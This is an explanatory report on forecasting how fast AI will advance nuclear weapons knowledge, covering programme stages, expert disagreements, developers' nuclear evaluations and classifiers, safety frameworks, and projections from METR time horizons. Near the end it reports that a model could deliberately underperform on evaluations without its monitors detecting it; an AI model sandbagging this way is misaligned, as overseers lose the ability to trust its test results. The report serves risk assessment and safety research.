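# Forecasting how fast AI will advance nuclear weapons knowledge

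## What a forecast of AI and nuclear knowledge has to predict

A nuclear weapon releases energy by splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms and, in more powerful types, by also fusing light ones. Building one requires fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and people who can turn it into a working device. Nine states have nuclear weapons. Nearly all the others have promised not to acquire them under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, and they let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their civil nuclear sites.

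For most of the nuclear age, few people had the skills to make nuclear weapons, and most of those who did worked for governments. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may change that. They learn from enormous amounts of text and can now explain science, write software and carry out long technical tasks. Governments, AI companies and arms control specialists want to know when these systems will materially help with weapons design or enrichment (raising the share of uranium-235 in uranium), and how soon a weapon could follow. Specialists call this help uplift, meaning how much better someone does at a task with an AI system than with other available resources, such as a library and a search engine.

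### The stages of a weapons programme

*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a year-long study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), divides the making of any weapon of mass destruction into five stages. For a nuclear weapon, the stages are roughly as follows.

| Stage | What the programme does | What it depends on most |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Learns the science, runs simulations, plans how to make material and parts | Knowledge and computing |
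| Acquisition | Obtains raw material, equipment and production plant | Money, suppliers, export controls |
| Production | Makes fissile material and components in quantity | Material, large plant, hands-on skill |
| Weaponisation | Turns fissile material into a usable weapon | Design knowledge, much of it secret, and hands-on skill |
| Delivery | Gives the weapon a reliable way to reach a target | Engineering and existing military hardware |

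A programme has to complete all five stages, so the other four limit how much help with any one of them can achieve. Bajema and Zarka expect AI to help programmes run simulations, operate enrichment plants more efficiently and manage supply chains. They still see production as the main barrier to nuclear weapons, because software can't make uranium or plutonium.

The stages also overlap, since designers can work while the enrichment plant is being built. A project's shortest possible length therefore depends on its critical path, the longest chain of tasks that must be done in sequence. In a hypothetical programme, obtaining the fissile material takes six years, design work done alongside it takes three, and final assembly takes one, for a total of seven years. An AI system that cuts the design work from three years to one would not shorten this programme, because the material would still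 arrive at the end of year six. If the state already had the material at the start, the same AI system would cut the total from four years to two.

### Public science, secret designs and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is whatever people can write down and pass on, such as an equation, a drawing or a procedure. Tacit knowledge is skill learned by doing, which written instructions do not fully convey. An experienced technician can often tell that a process is going wrong before they can say why, while a newcomer with the same manual cannot.

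Only part of explicit nuclear knowledge is secret. Physicists published much of the basic science before governments restricted the subject, and universities, hospitals and the civil power industry still need it. Design detail came out of state weapons laboratories and has little civil use, and governments classify it so that others cannot copy it. Bajema and Zarka write that a model can easily search and process the open literature, but that information specific to weapons design is hard to get. They warn that this information may not stay hard to get, because as nuclear-armed states digitise their records, those records become a target for AI-assisted hacking.

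A model that teaches textbook reactor physics well therefore proves little by itself, because it saves a student time but gives a weapons programme hardly anything that a good library would not. A model would matter much more if it could work out government secrets from public science or replace an experienced person in the workshop. Bajema and Zarka are sceptical that AI can replace tacit knowledge in the near term. They grant that it can put some expert insight into words and suggest fixes when something fails, but they think it cannot supply the dexterity and judgement that come from years of practice. Developments that would change their view include AI that works through capable robots, and models that match human knowledge in every field and begin to advance science on their own.

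### Capability, access, programme length and detection

Talk of "when AI will be able to help build a bomb" tends to run together four quantities.

The capability date is when a model anywhere can first do a stated task to a stated standard. Developers try to set such standards in advance as capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they say stronger safeguards are needed. The date may well pass unnoticed. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (2026) points out that AI companies may be the first to see a new ability, but that weapons experts are needed to judge when it becomes a real security risk. Secrecy separates the two groups. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), a research update from an industry body of leading AI developers, describes how companies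 without access to sensitive information struggle to design meaningful tests or decide where to set a threshold. Any published capability date is therefore likely to be later than the true one or based on a proxy.

The access date is when a particular actor can use that ability for this purpose, so each actor has its own. A company may keep its strongest model to itself for months, and safeguards may block the relevant requests after release. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, may later reach the same level without those safeguards. A rich state can also build its own system on its own data, which Bajema and Zarka regard as a serious advantage. To do so, it needs computing power, carefully prepared data and staff who understand both AI and nuclear engineering, and such people rarely work in the same institution.

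A programme's length is the time from the decision to build a weapon to the completion of the first one. AI does not make that decision. Bajema and Zarka complain that much writing on AI and weapons ignores intent, and a forecast that ignores it will treat every capable state as a proliferator. An AI system that becomes available halfway through a programme can shorten only the remaining half.

Finally, a forecast has to predict the detection date, when outsiders notice the programme. Enriching uranium and reprocessing used reactor fuel to extract plutonium require large plants or give off traces that instruments can detect. Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that monitoring has long concentrated on the production of fissile material because weaponisation gives far fewer signs. Even this monitoring can fail, as it did when inspectors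 largely missed Iraq's extensive secret programme until 1991. The detection date also depends on the state's strategy, and Allison and Herzog borrow three strategies from the political scientist Vipin Narang. A hedging state builds up technical ability inside a legal civil programme and puts off the decision to build a weapon, a hiding state works in secret, and a sprinting state races openly.

The date a weapon is finished is the date of the decision to build it plus the length of the programme. Warning time is the interval between the first detectable sign of a weapons effort and a finished weapon, so a faster programme does not always mean less warning. If AI saves a year of desk research before anyone could have noticed the effort, the first sign and the weapon both come a year sooner, and warning time is unchanged. Warning time falls by a full year if AI instead shortens weaponisation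 by a year after inspectors have already found the enrichment plant.

### Why the same advance means different things to different actors

A non-state group, such as a terrorist organisation, lacks nuclear material, facilities, trained staff, and a territory where it can work undisturbed for years. Better answers to technical questions would not provide any of these. Many experts told Bajema and Zarka that an actor who needs AI for the basic technical questions is probably unable to put the answers into practice. The nuclear security specialists whom the Frontier Model Forum consulted worried less about such a group designing a weapon than about AI helping it plan the theft of nuclear material or the sabotage of a nuclear site.

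A state that starts with little nuclear capability has territory, money and time, but few people who have done the work before. It could use AI to sort through the open literature, train engineers and find faults in its manufacturing. In theory, this could save a lot of time, because the state has so much left to learn. But it would still have to build the plant and produce the material, so more knowledge would shorten its programme only where a lack of knowledge was causing the delay.

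A latent state, one that has the technical base for a weapon but has chosen not to build one, is in almost the opposite position. Allison and Herzog count about ten technologically advanced members of the non-proliferation treaty that have complete knowledge of the fuel cycle (the chain of processes from uranium ore to reactor fuel and the handling of the used fuel) but no weapon. Such a state has the engineers and at least some of the industry. It still needs a political decision, any fissile material it lacks, and weaponisation, the stage that depends heavily on design knowledge and is hardest to see from outside. An AI advance in design would therefore affect its timeline sooner than anyone else's. The effect might still be small, since a state with a strong scientific community could assemble a design team without AI. AI might then reduce the number of people who need to know about the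 work more than the years it takes.

Nuclear-armed states solved the basic problems decades ago, so for them AI is a way to do existing work faster. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a record of a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, names simulated explosions, ageing and safety as areas of weapons research that AI might partly automate, because they have accumulated so much data. These states also hold the classified records that everyone else's models lack. An advance in their laboratories adds to what an arsenal can do, but it is little help in predicting how soon a tenth state might have nuclear weapons.

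Bajema and Zarka give different answers about which of these actors gains most. In their main text, they give the advantage to states with strong expertise and resources. In their appendix, they see more effect on countries newly pursuing a weapon than on established nuclear powers, which have already refined their designs. The two statements are consistent if the gain depends both on how much an actor still has to solve and on how well it can use the help. In that case, because a group with no technical base can't use the help well and an established power has little left to solve, the states in between would gain most, especially the latent ones.

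### Material or experts

Specialists disagree about how much any of this matters, and the disagreement comes down to what has held programmes back.

The Frontier Model Forum argues that the main obstacle for a malicious actor is obtaining high-quality nuclear material, so it may make more sense to strengthen the protection of sites and stocks than to concentrate on the knowledge in AI models. Bajema and Zarka reach a similar conclusion about nuclear programmes in general, and judge that AI does not significantly reduce their overall cost and risk. The Forum's workshops dealt with the theft of material and the sabotage of civil facilities. They deliberately left out weapons development because the participants could not make progress on it without classified information. The Forum's argument is therefore a good one about terrorists, who would have to steal their material, but it does not cover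 states that make their own.

Allison and Herzog, by contrast, argue that a shortage of skilled personnel has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, and that AI may soon supply the missing expertise. They apply this argument to the fuel cycle as well as to weapons design. In their worst case, leading AI systems rival whole weapons design teams "within just a few years". They present this as a possibility and don't derive a date for it.

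The disagreement is partly about how AI improves. Bajema and Zarka assume that a model needs large amounts of relevant data, and nuclear weapons data are scarce and secret. They also expect commercial AI to spill over less into the nuclear field than into biology or chemistry, because the nuclear sector has fewer commercial ties. Allison and Herzog answer that general-purpose models don't need a nuclear market. Companies train them in mathematics, programming and scientific reasoning because customers pay for those skills, and the same training also makes the models more competent in areas relevant to weapons. In 2025 they were already arguing that models had begun to produce new proofs and algorithms, which weakens the claim that AI can only repeat its training data. Their view on this point has been gaining support, although producing a new proof is different from building a working enrichment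 plant.

Allison and Herzog consider an older objection from Montgomery, another scholar of proliferation, that states have often struggled to absorb new technology into their nuclear programmes because it is complex and requires tacit knowledge, and because their institutions are weak. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is already widespread in commerce, so most states will have people who can use it, much as Ukraine's drone-racing hobbyists became the core of its military drone force. This analogy may not carry over to enrichment plants, which are more expensive, slower to test and harder to replace than drones.

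Both camps accept that even superintelligent design tools would run into limits on material and throughput, and Allison and Herzog build a ceiling into their model for that reason. The camps disagree about how much of the time and failure in producing fissile material comes from those physical limits, and how much from a shortage of people who know how to run the plant. If the shortage accounts for most of it, then expertise is part of the material bottleneck, and AI could loosen it.

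### Forecasts that already exist

A search found no public forecast of when AI will have specific nuclear-relevant abilities, such as being able to do a given share of a weapons designer's work. Several forecasts predict closely related things instead.

Some forecasts predict outcomes, such as who will have nuclear weapons or how many people they will kill. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the forecast for *Will a non-state actor develop their own nuclear weapon by 2030?* was 1% in October 2024, with 118 people taking part. On another Metaculus question, posted by the user NathanpmYoung (2023), about how many states will have nuclear weapons by 2030, forecasters in November 2025 gave nine a 50% chance, ten 31% and eleven 9.1%. Open Nuclear Network (2024) asked experts and forecasters with strong track records for the chance that nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people before 2045.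 The median was 5% among the experts and 1% among the forecasters. Probabilities like these depend on political will, material and luck as well as knowledge. If a lack of material is what stops non-state groups, AI could transform nuclear knowledge and barely change the 1% forecast for them.

Other work predicts how AI will affect states that already have arsenals. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), professional forecasters look about five years ahead at AI in nuclear command systems, tension between the United States and China, and nuclear use. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* predicts that AI-assisted research could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. This prediction is relevant to the balance between existing nuclear powers, not to warhead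 design or enrichment. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) makes nine falsifiable forecasts about a first major attack, which it predicts will be cyber, biological or chemical.

The nearest thing to a dated capability forecast is a prediction market, *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4*, about the safeguard level that the AI company Anthropic places above its ASL-3. It is a poor guide here because the danger category behind ASL-3 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, so a model could reach such a threshold on biology alone. The market is also thinly traded. In December 2025 its traders gave 50% to a date before the first half of 2028 but only 48% to a date before the second half, although the later deadline can't be less likely to be met.

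VCDNP (2025) offers a likely reason for the gap. The AI community has discussed nuclear weapons less than biological or chemical ones, perhaps because progress seems to require deep nuclear expertise and access to classified material. People with that expertise and access rarely publish forecasts. Bajema and Zarka consulted many such specialists and looked five to ten years ahead, but gave no dates for milestones in that period.

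## Tests of AI models on nuclear questions

No dated forecast exists for when AI will reach a given nuclear ability, so forecasters have to work from data. The obvious source is the tests that AI companies run before releasing a model and describe in a document called a system card. If a company gave every new model the same nuclear test, and if someone knew which score meant a model could give real help to a weapons programme, a forecaster could extend the trend in scores to estimate when a model would reach that score.

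Public test results do not allow a forecast of how fast AI will advance nuclear weapons knowledge. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published nuclear scores for its models in 2024. By late 2026, safety testing at OpenAI and at Anthropic, which makes Claude, concentrated on other dangers, mainly biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. The US government has tested models using people who know nuclear weapons secrets, but the results are not public.

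### How the tests work

The simplest test is a fixed set of questions with known answers, usually multiple choice. It is cheap to run and a developer can repeat it exactly, but it measures a model's knowledge more than what anyone could do with it. In red-teaming, specialists talk with the model at length, look for ways it could cause harm and rate what they find. This is closer to real use, though the rating depends on who gives it. Researchers have also run controlled trials, mostly in biology, that compare people who have a model with people who don't.

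Safety training affects the results of all these methods, because a public chatbot refuses many questions about weapons and a refusal lowers the score just as a wrong answer does. Developers therefore often test a version without this training, which OpenAI has called "pre-mitigation" and Anthropic calls "helpful-only".

### OpenAI's tests of o1

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) has a separate section on nuclear and radiological weapons. The model, o1, was one of the first to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI gave it two sets of multiple-choice questions, both written by Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

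The larger set has 222 questions on nuclear engineering, emphasizing subjects that matter for non-proliferation, such as detection, reactor physics and enrichment technology. o1 beat GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model earlier that year, by 20% on these questions, which presumably means percentage points. The smaller set has 87 questions on unclassified but potentially sensitive material. They require expert and tacit knowledge, calculation, and connections between fields. The released version of o1 scored 70% on this set.

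OpenAI also had nine specialists, with experience in industry and government, hold 42 conversations with the pre-mitigation version. They rated each conversation Low, Medium, High or Critical for the help it gave towards a nuclear or radiological weapon. They first rated four conversations High, but additional experts reviewed those four and lowered them all. The final count was 32 Low and 10 Medium. The released version refused all the Medium and High requests, and OpenAI rated it Low.

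Qualified people disagreed about whether four of the conversations, almost a tenth of the total, crossed the threshold for a High rating. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a critique of the tests on o1's predecessor, explains that under OpenAI's commitments at the time, a High rating would have delayed release until the company added safeguards. Forecasts of when models will cross that threshold are subject to the same disagreement.

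The 70% is harder still to interpret because OpenAI reports no human score for the same questions. It does report human scores for a similar test of tacit knowledge in biology, on which the median expert got 57% and experts answering by consensus got 80%. Without such figures for the nuclear test, 70% could be better than most specialists would score or well below. The test also has only 87 questions, so chance alone gives the score a margin of error of about ten points either way. Multiple-choice questions can test only the tacit knowledge that someone has managed to put into words. The critique raises a related objection to OpenAI's use of multiple-choice tests in biology as a substitute for measuring help in a real laboratory.

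The largest limitation, which OpenAI acknowledges, is that it used no classified information. It therefore could not assess some steps in weapons development, and it writes that a comprehensive evaluation would need the US Department of Energy. Its conclusion that the released model could not meaningfully assist a weapons effort applies only to what it could test. OpenAI also describes the results of all its danger tests as a lower bound, since better prompting, further training or weeks of use might bring out more ability. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz argues that the data did not come from the model OpenAI released, and that o1 scored so badly on many of the danger tests that OpenAI must have failed to draw out its ability.

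Anyone using OpenAI's headline ratings instead of the scores would also have gone wrong, because OpenAI then gave a single rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It rated pre-mitigation o1 Medium for CBRN because the model could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* also gave the next model in the line a single CBRN rating of Medium. A chart of these ratings over time would mostly show progress in biology.

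### Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration

In April 2024, Anthropic began a partnership with the Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear arsenal. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude models for a year in what Anthropic calls a secure environment. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the purpose of the partnership was to find ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments.

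This arrangement deals with the problem that OpenAI described, because NNSA staff can tell when a model's answer comes close to classified design information.

NNSA then drew up a list of signs that separate a worrying conversation about weapons from an ordinary one about energy, medicine or policy, and wrote it at a classification level that allowed Anthropic to receive it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. Because NNSA could not share secrets and Anthropic could not share users' data, they tested the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

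Every error in the test was a missed weapons query. These misses made up 5.2% of the weapons queries and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 divided by 5.2) were weapons queries. The share in real traffic is far lower, since few people discuss nuclear subjects with Claude at all. When Anthropic began running the classifier on a share of real conversations, it did raise false alarms, for example on discussions of news from the Middle East. A second program, which reviewed flagged conversations together, classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

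The 96% figure measures how well a filter recognises a type of conversation. A filter could score 96% whether the model behind it knows almost nothing or a great deal, so the figure is easy to misuse in a forecast. The classifier affects the access date for people who use Claude through Anthropic, but it does not change the capability date or restrict an open-weight model running on computers Anthropic does not control.

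Anthropic's account omits the red-teaming findings, which would be relevant to the capability date. It does not include scores, the names of the models tested, or the result that would have counted as a failure, and it does not show whether later models gave more help than earlier ones. Anthropic also has not published the list of warning signs or the number of real conversations that the classifier flagged.

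What the partners did next is weak evidence of the test results. They may have built a filter because NNSA had found something alarming, or only because a filter was an easy precaution. Anthropic kept releasing models, which suggests that the tests found nothing it considered disqualifying, but nothing in its account indicates that NNSA had a say over releases.

Published tests therefore exclude the secret material, and people who know that material have not published the results of their tests. Secrecy is also likely to bias which results are published. A finding that a model knows little about weapons design is fairly safe to announce, while a finding that it has worked out something classified would probably be classified too. The public record would therefore probably look reassuring whether or not a model had worked out anything classified.

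### Where nuclear weapons stand in current safety policies

In April 2025, soon after the o1 tests, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out its danger levels, and moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its "tracked" categories to its "research" categories. Only tracked categories have defined levels that trigger safeguards. One of OpenAI's conditions for tracking a risk is that it can be measured, and nuclear risk is difficult for a company without security clearance to measure.

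Nuclear weapons had not returned to the tracked list by November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has capability sections on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the ratings for the stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra: Critical for cybersecurity and High for the other two. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) notes that the biological part runs from page 7 to page 22. The card has no capability section on nuclear weapons, so the 2024 scores have no obvious successor there, though OpenAI may still have run nuclear tests.

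Anthropic's policy has moved in a similar direction. Its earlier ASL-3 safeguard level was tied to all four kinds of CBRN weapon. The 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, sets out two weapons thresholds, both for chemical and biological weapons only. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use such a weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce world-class specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic's product page for its newest model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists cybersecurity, biology and chemistry as the fields in which misuse could be serious. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes safeguards for cybersecurity and biology.

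Anthropic's policy also mentions weapons research in a separate threshold, for AI that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic lists weapons development as an example, alongside energy, robotics and AI itself. This threshold comes close to the worst case that Allison and Herzog describe, in which AI rivals a whole weapons design team. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the threshold, but both of its reasons are about AI research. The company had not seen AI double the pace of its own progress for a sustained period, and the model was not close to replacing its research staff. A model could conceivably be weak at running an AI laboratory and strong at the physics and simulation that a weapons team needs, or the reverse.

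Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in version 3.1 of April 2026, still treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as one category. Its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, are the minimum abilities a model would need to open a foreseeable route to severe harm. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the new version adds an earlier "tracked" level, which starts a proportionate assessment before a model reaches the critical one. A search found no safety report on Gemini 4, Google's current model, so it can't count as evidence either way. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also keeps the combined category, assessing CBRN alongside cybersecurity and harmful manipulation.

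| Developer | Main danger categories in 2026 | Place of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Outside the tracked categories since April 2025 |
| Anthropic | Biology and chemistry; autonomy, including automated research | No threshold of their own; weapons development is an example under automated research |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Inside the CBRN category |
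| xAI | CBRN; cybersecurity; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Inside the CBRN category |

Evaluations labelled "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) may include little nuclear testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what seven companies each disclosed about a leading model. Anthropic did well in this comparison, with at least ten CBRN evaluations of Claude Opus 4, but nearly all of those the institute lists are biological, covering virology, DNA synthesis and the acquisition of bioweapons. The institute found no CBRN evaluations of DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model.

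OpenAI said in 2024 that it concentrated on chemical and biological threats because they have the lowest barriers to entry of any catastrophic risk. That is a sensible reason, and it fits the Frontier Model Forum's view that the obstacle for nuclear terrorists is getting material. But the reasoning concerns individuals and small groups, as does the wording of a threshold like CB-1. Latent states probably have the most to gain from nuclear knowledge, and a threshold like CB-2, which is about replacing scarce specialists on a well-resourced team, would suit them much better. Anthropic has written such a threshold only for chemical and biological weapons.

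### Open tests of civilian nuclear work

Civilian nuclear work is much less secret than weapons work, so outsiders can test models on it and publish everything. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy Research* (Almeldein et al., 2025) describes a one-day workshop at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where fourteen teams of researchers tried ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other models on fission and fusion problems. The models were good at surveying the literature, spotting gaps in research and planning a study. They had trouble with new materials, advanced simulation code, and specialised details that an expert had to check.

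This trial by experienced users had no common score, so it cannot show a trend unless someone repeats it with the same tasks and similar teams. Its list of weaknesses is probably out of date, because models can improve a lot from one version to the next. For instance, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks that a model carries out by itself, while its immediate predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 52.6%.

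A repeated civilian benchmark would still be useful because it would be public and could test the long, practical tasks that multiple-choice questions miss. It would also cover some of the knowledge a state needs to produce fissile material, since reactors and enrichment plants have civil uses. It would provide little information about weaponisation. For a latent state, a high score would suggest that AI could save time on civilian work, not that it could supply an ability the state lacks.

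### Why the scores make a poor forecast

The improvement with o1 looks like a single jump that came with the new reasoning models, which is not enough to estimate a rate of progress. Between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1 in December, the score on the 222 questions rose by 20 points. If the 87-question score kept rising at that pace from 70%, it would reach 100% in the autumn of 2025. But on the 87 questions, nearly all the improvement came between GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early version of o1 released in September. The score was flat from o1-preview to o1, so a projection starting from o1-preview would never reach 100%.

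Scores also understate progress near the top of the scale. As a model improves, it has fewer questions left to get right, so equal gains in ability produce smaller and smaller gains in score. In the standard statistical model of test-taking, an AI model whose ability rose by the same amount each year might score 50%, then 88%, 98% and 99.8%. The last gain would look like stagnation even though progress had not slowed. Errors in the answer key can also affect scores near the top more than differences between models do.

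Developers respond by writing harder tests, which makes scores difficult to compare over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replacing earlier safety tests on which the company's models had scored near the maximum. It warns that scores from older cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because the questions, graders and policies all change. Thresholds also change. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. These changes make it hard to project when a model will reach a threshold, since that requires both comparable scores and a fixed threshold.

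OpenAI did not publish what score on its nuclear question sets would have meant High risk, and no published NNSA result includes a pass mark. Even a published threshold might not measure risk well, because a model that got only half the questions right could be very useful if it was reliable on the one problem holding a team up.

Refusals can also hide a model's abilities, to a degree that depends on the test. On OpenAI's 87 questions, o1 scored about the same with and without its safety training, so refusals hid little or nothing. In the open conversations they hid a great deal, because the released model refused every request that specialists had rated Medium or High. An outsider with access only to that version might have concluded that the model had no worrying ability. In 2026, Anthropic found that refusals lowered Mythos 5.1's scores on several chemical and biological tests, so it took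 some scores from an earlier helpful-only version, which still refused occasionally.

When Fable 5.2's safeguards flag a question about biology or cybersecurity, Anthropic often passes it to an older, less capable Claude model, so an outside tester who does not notice the switch will record the wrong model's score. As companies strengthen their safeguards, public tests could show dangerous ability falling while it is actually rising. Models may also become able to fail tests on purpose. In experiments that pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, OpenAI found that the model could underperform in an evaluation without the monitors detecting it.

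These faults bias forecasts in opposite directions. Refusals, weak prompting and the lack of classified questions make models look less dangerous than they are, which would make a forecast too late. Treating textbook knowledge as practical help has the opposite effect. Nobody outside government can say which error is larger, so a forecaster cannot correct for them by adding or subtracting a few years. The o1 results are better used as evidence that, in late 2024, a model without safeguards gave some specialists moderate help with unclassified parts of the subject.

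A more useful measure exists for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes how the company studied several serious past attacks with experts, estimated the resources each step required, and assessed how far foreseeable AI could reduce them. Forecasters could apply the same method to the five stages of a weapons programme to estimate the labour and time saved. They could use these estimates in a timeline, unlike a percentage of correct answers. Historians could supply some of the figures from well-documented programmes. Figures for weaponisation, the most secret stage, would be the hardest to obtain.

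## Projecting from the general rate of AI progress

Since no nuclear score can be extended into the future, most people who want a date use a trend in general AI ability instead. They fit a curve to a measure that testers have recorded for years, choose the level that would matter for nuclear work, and calculate when the curve will reach it. Allison and Herzog also use a doubling time in their mathematical model of proliferation. The hardest step is choosing the level, because nobody has published a measurement of how much general ability a nuclear task requires.

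### METR's time horizon

The usual measure is the time horizon, devised by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that a model should complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should manage about half the tasks that take an expert two hours. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than how long the model can keep working. When models succeed, they are usually several times faster than people.

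Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. METR pays professionals in those fields to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the model six times on each task, looks for cheating, and fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

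Results vary a lot around this average from task to task. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon has grown exponentially since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time at about 196 days over the whole period and 131 days for models released since 2023. The tests then became too easy for the best models, and by May METR had warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, uses much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models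 such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report puts the doubling time at 3.6 months.

### From a doubling time to a date

If the horizon is H0 today and doubles every d months, then after t months it will be H0 × 2^(t/d). Setting this equal to the required horizon, H*, and solving for t gives:

t = d × log2(H*/H0)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come. The current value of H0 is 40 hours, about one working week. If some piece of nuclear engineering requires a horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, the ratio is 50, which takes 5.6 doublings. That means about 40 months at the older rate of one doubling every seven months, 23 months at one every four months, and 20 months at the latest rate of one every 3.6 months. The projections in the table start from METR's update of 20 November 2026.

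| Required horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 hours (five working weeks) | 2.3 | March 2028 | August 2027 | July 2027 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 5.6 | March 2030 | October 2028 | July 2028 |
| 20,000 hours (ten working years) | 9.0 | February 2032 | November 2029 | July 2029 |

The 2,000 hours is only an example, and the date depends heavily on it. A tenfold error in H* shifts the date by 3.3 doublings, which is 23 months at the older rate and 12 months at the latest one. A forecaster who doesn't know whether a task needs 200 hours or 20,000 can't choose between 2027 and 2029, even with a perfectly known doubling time.

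The doubling time is also uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a doubling time of 129 days from METR's earlier fit for models since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. That interval alone would put the 2,000-hour crossing 19 to 29 months away.

H0 also goes out of date quickly. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Reaching 2,000 hours from there takes 8.6 doublings, which at an assumed seven months per doubling gives a date of January 2031. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the same rate gives March 2030.

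A real forecast of the year-end horizon, made that January and described in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), had the same problem. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, chose a median of 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with an 80th percentile of around 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, although the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66, and the frontier was at about 40 by November. The long-run trend was therefore too slow by at least one doubling in less than a year, though METR's change of tasks may explain part of the difference.

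### What horizon a nuclear task needs

METR counts work as a single task only if people can't easily split it up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks. The total labour in a weapons programme is therefore a bad choice for H*, the required horizon. A hypothetical design effort might take 500 person-years and still consist mostly of calculations that one engineer can each finish in a few weeks. Someone also has to decide which calculations to do and notice when two of them conflict, and that may be a single task lasting years. Models may be months or several years from reaching H*, depending on which part of the work a forecaster has in mind.

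The hours must also be those needed by someone new to the project. METR's professionals know their field but not the particular project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. If a veteran of an enrichment plant solves a problem in a day and a capable engineer from outside would need a week, the week is the figure to compare with a model's horizon. Using the veteran's day would make the forecast too early by 2.3 doublings, or about eight months at the latest rate.

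A 50% success rate is useful if someone can spot a failure and try again, as with software that either runs or crashes, but much less useful if a mistake stays hidden until an expensive component fails. Metavert gives a 50% horizon of probably 16 hours or more for the strongest models in METR's earlier tests, but an 80% horizon of only three to four hours. Models therefore need at least two more doublings, or seven months, to complete tasks of the same length at 80% reliability. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

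All these figures also describe a single AI agent. Developers now run agents in large teams, which may complete projects well beyond any one agent's horizon if they can divide the work. That would bring the date forward, but nobody has measured by how much for engineering.

### How solid the trend is

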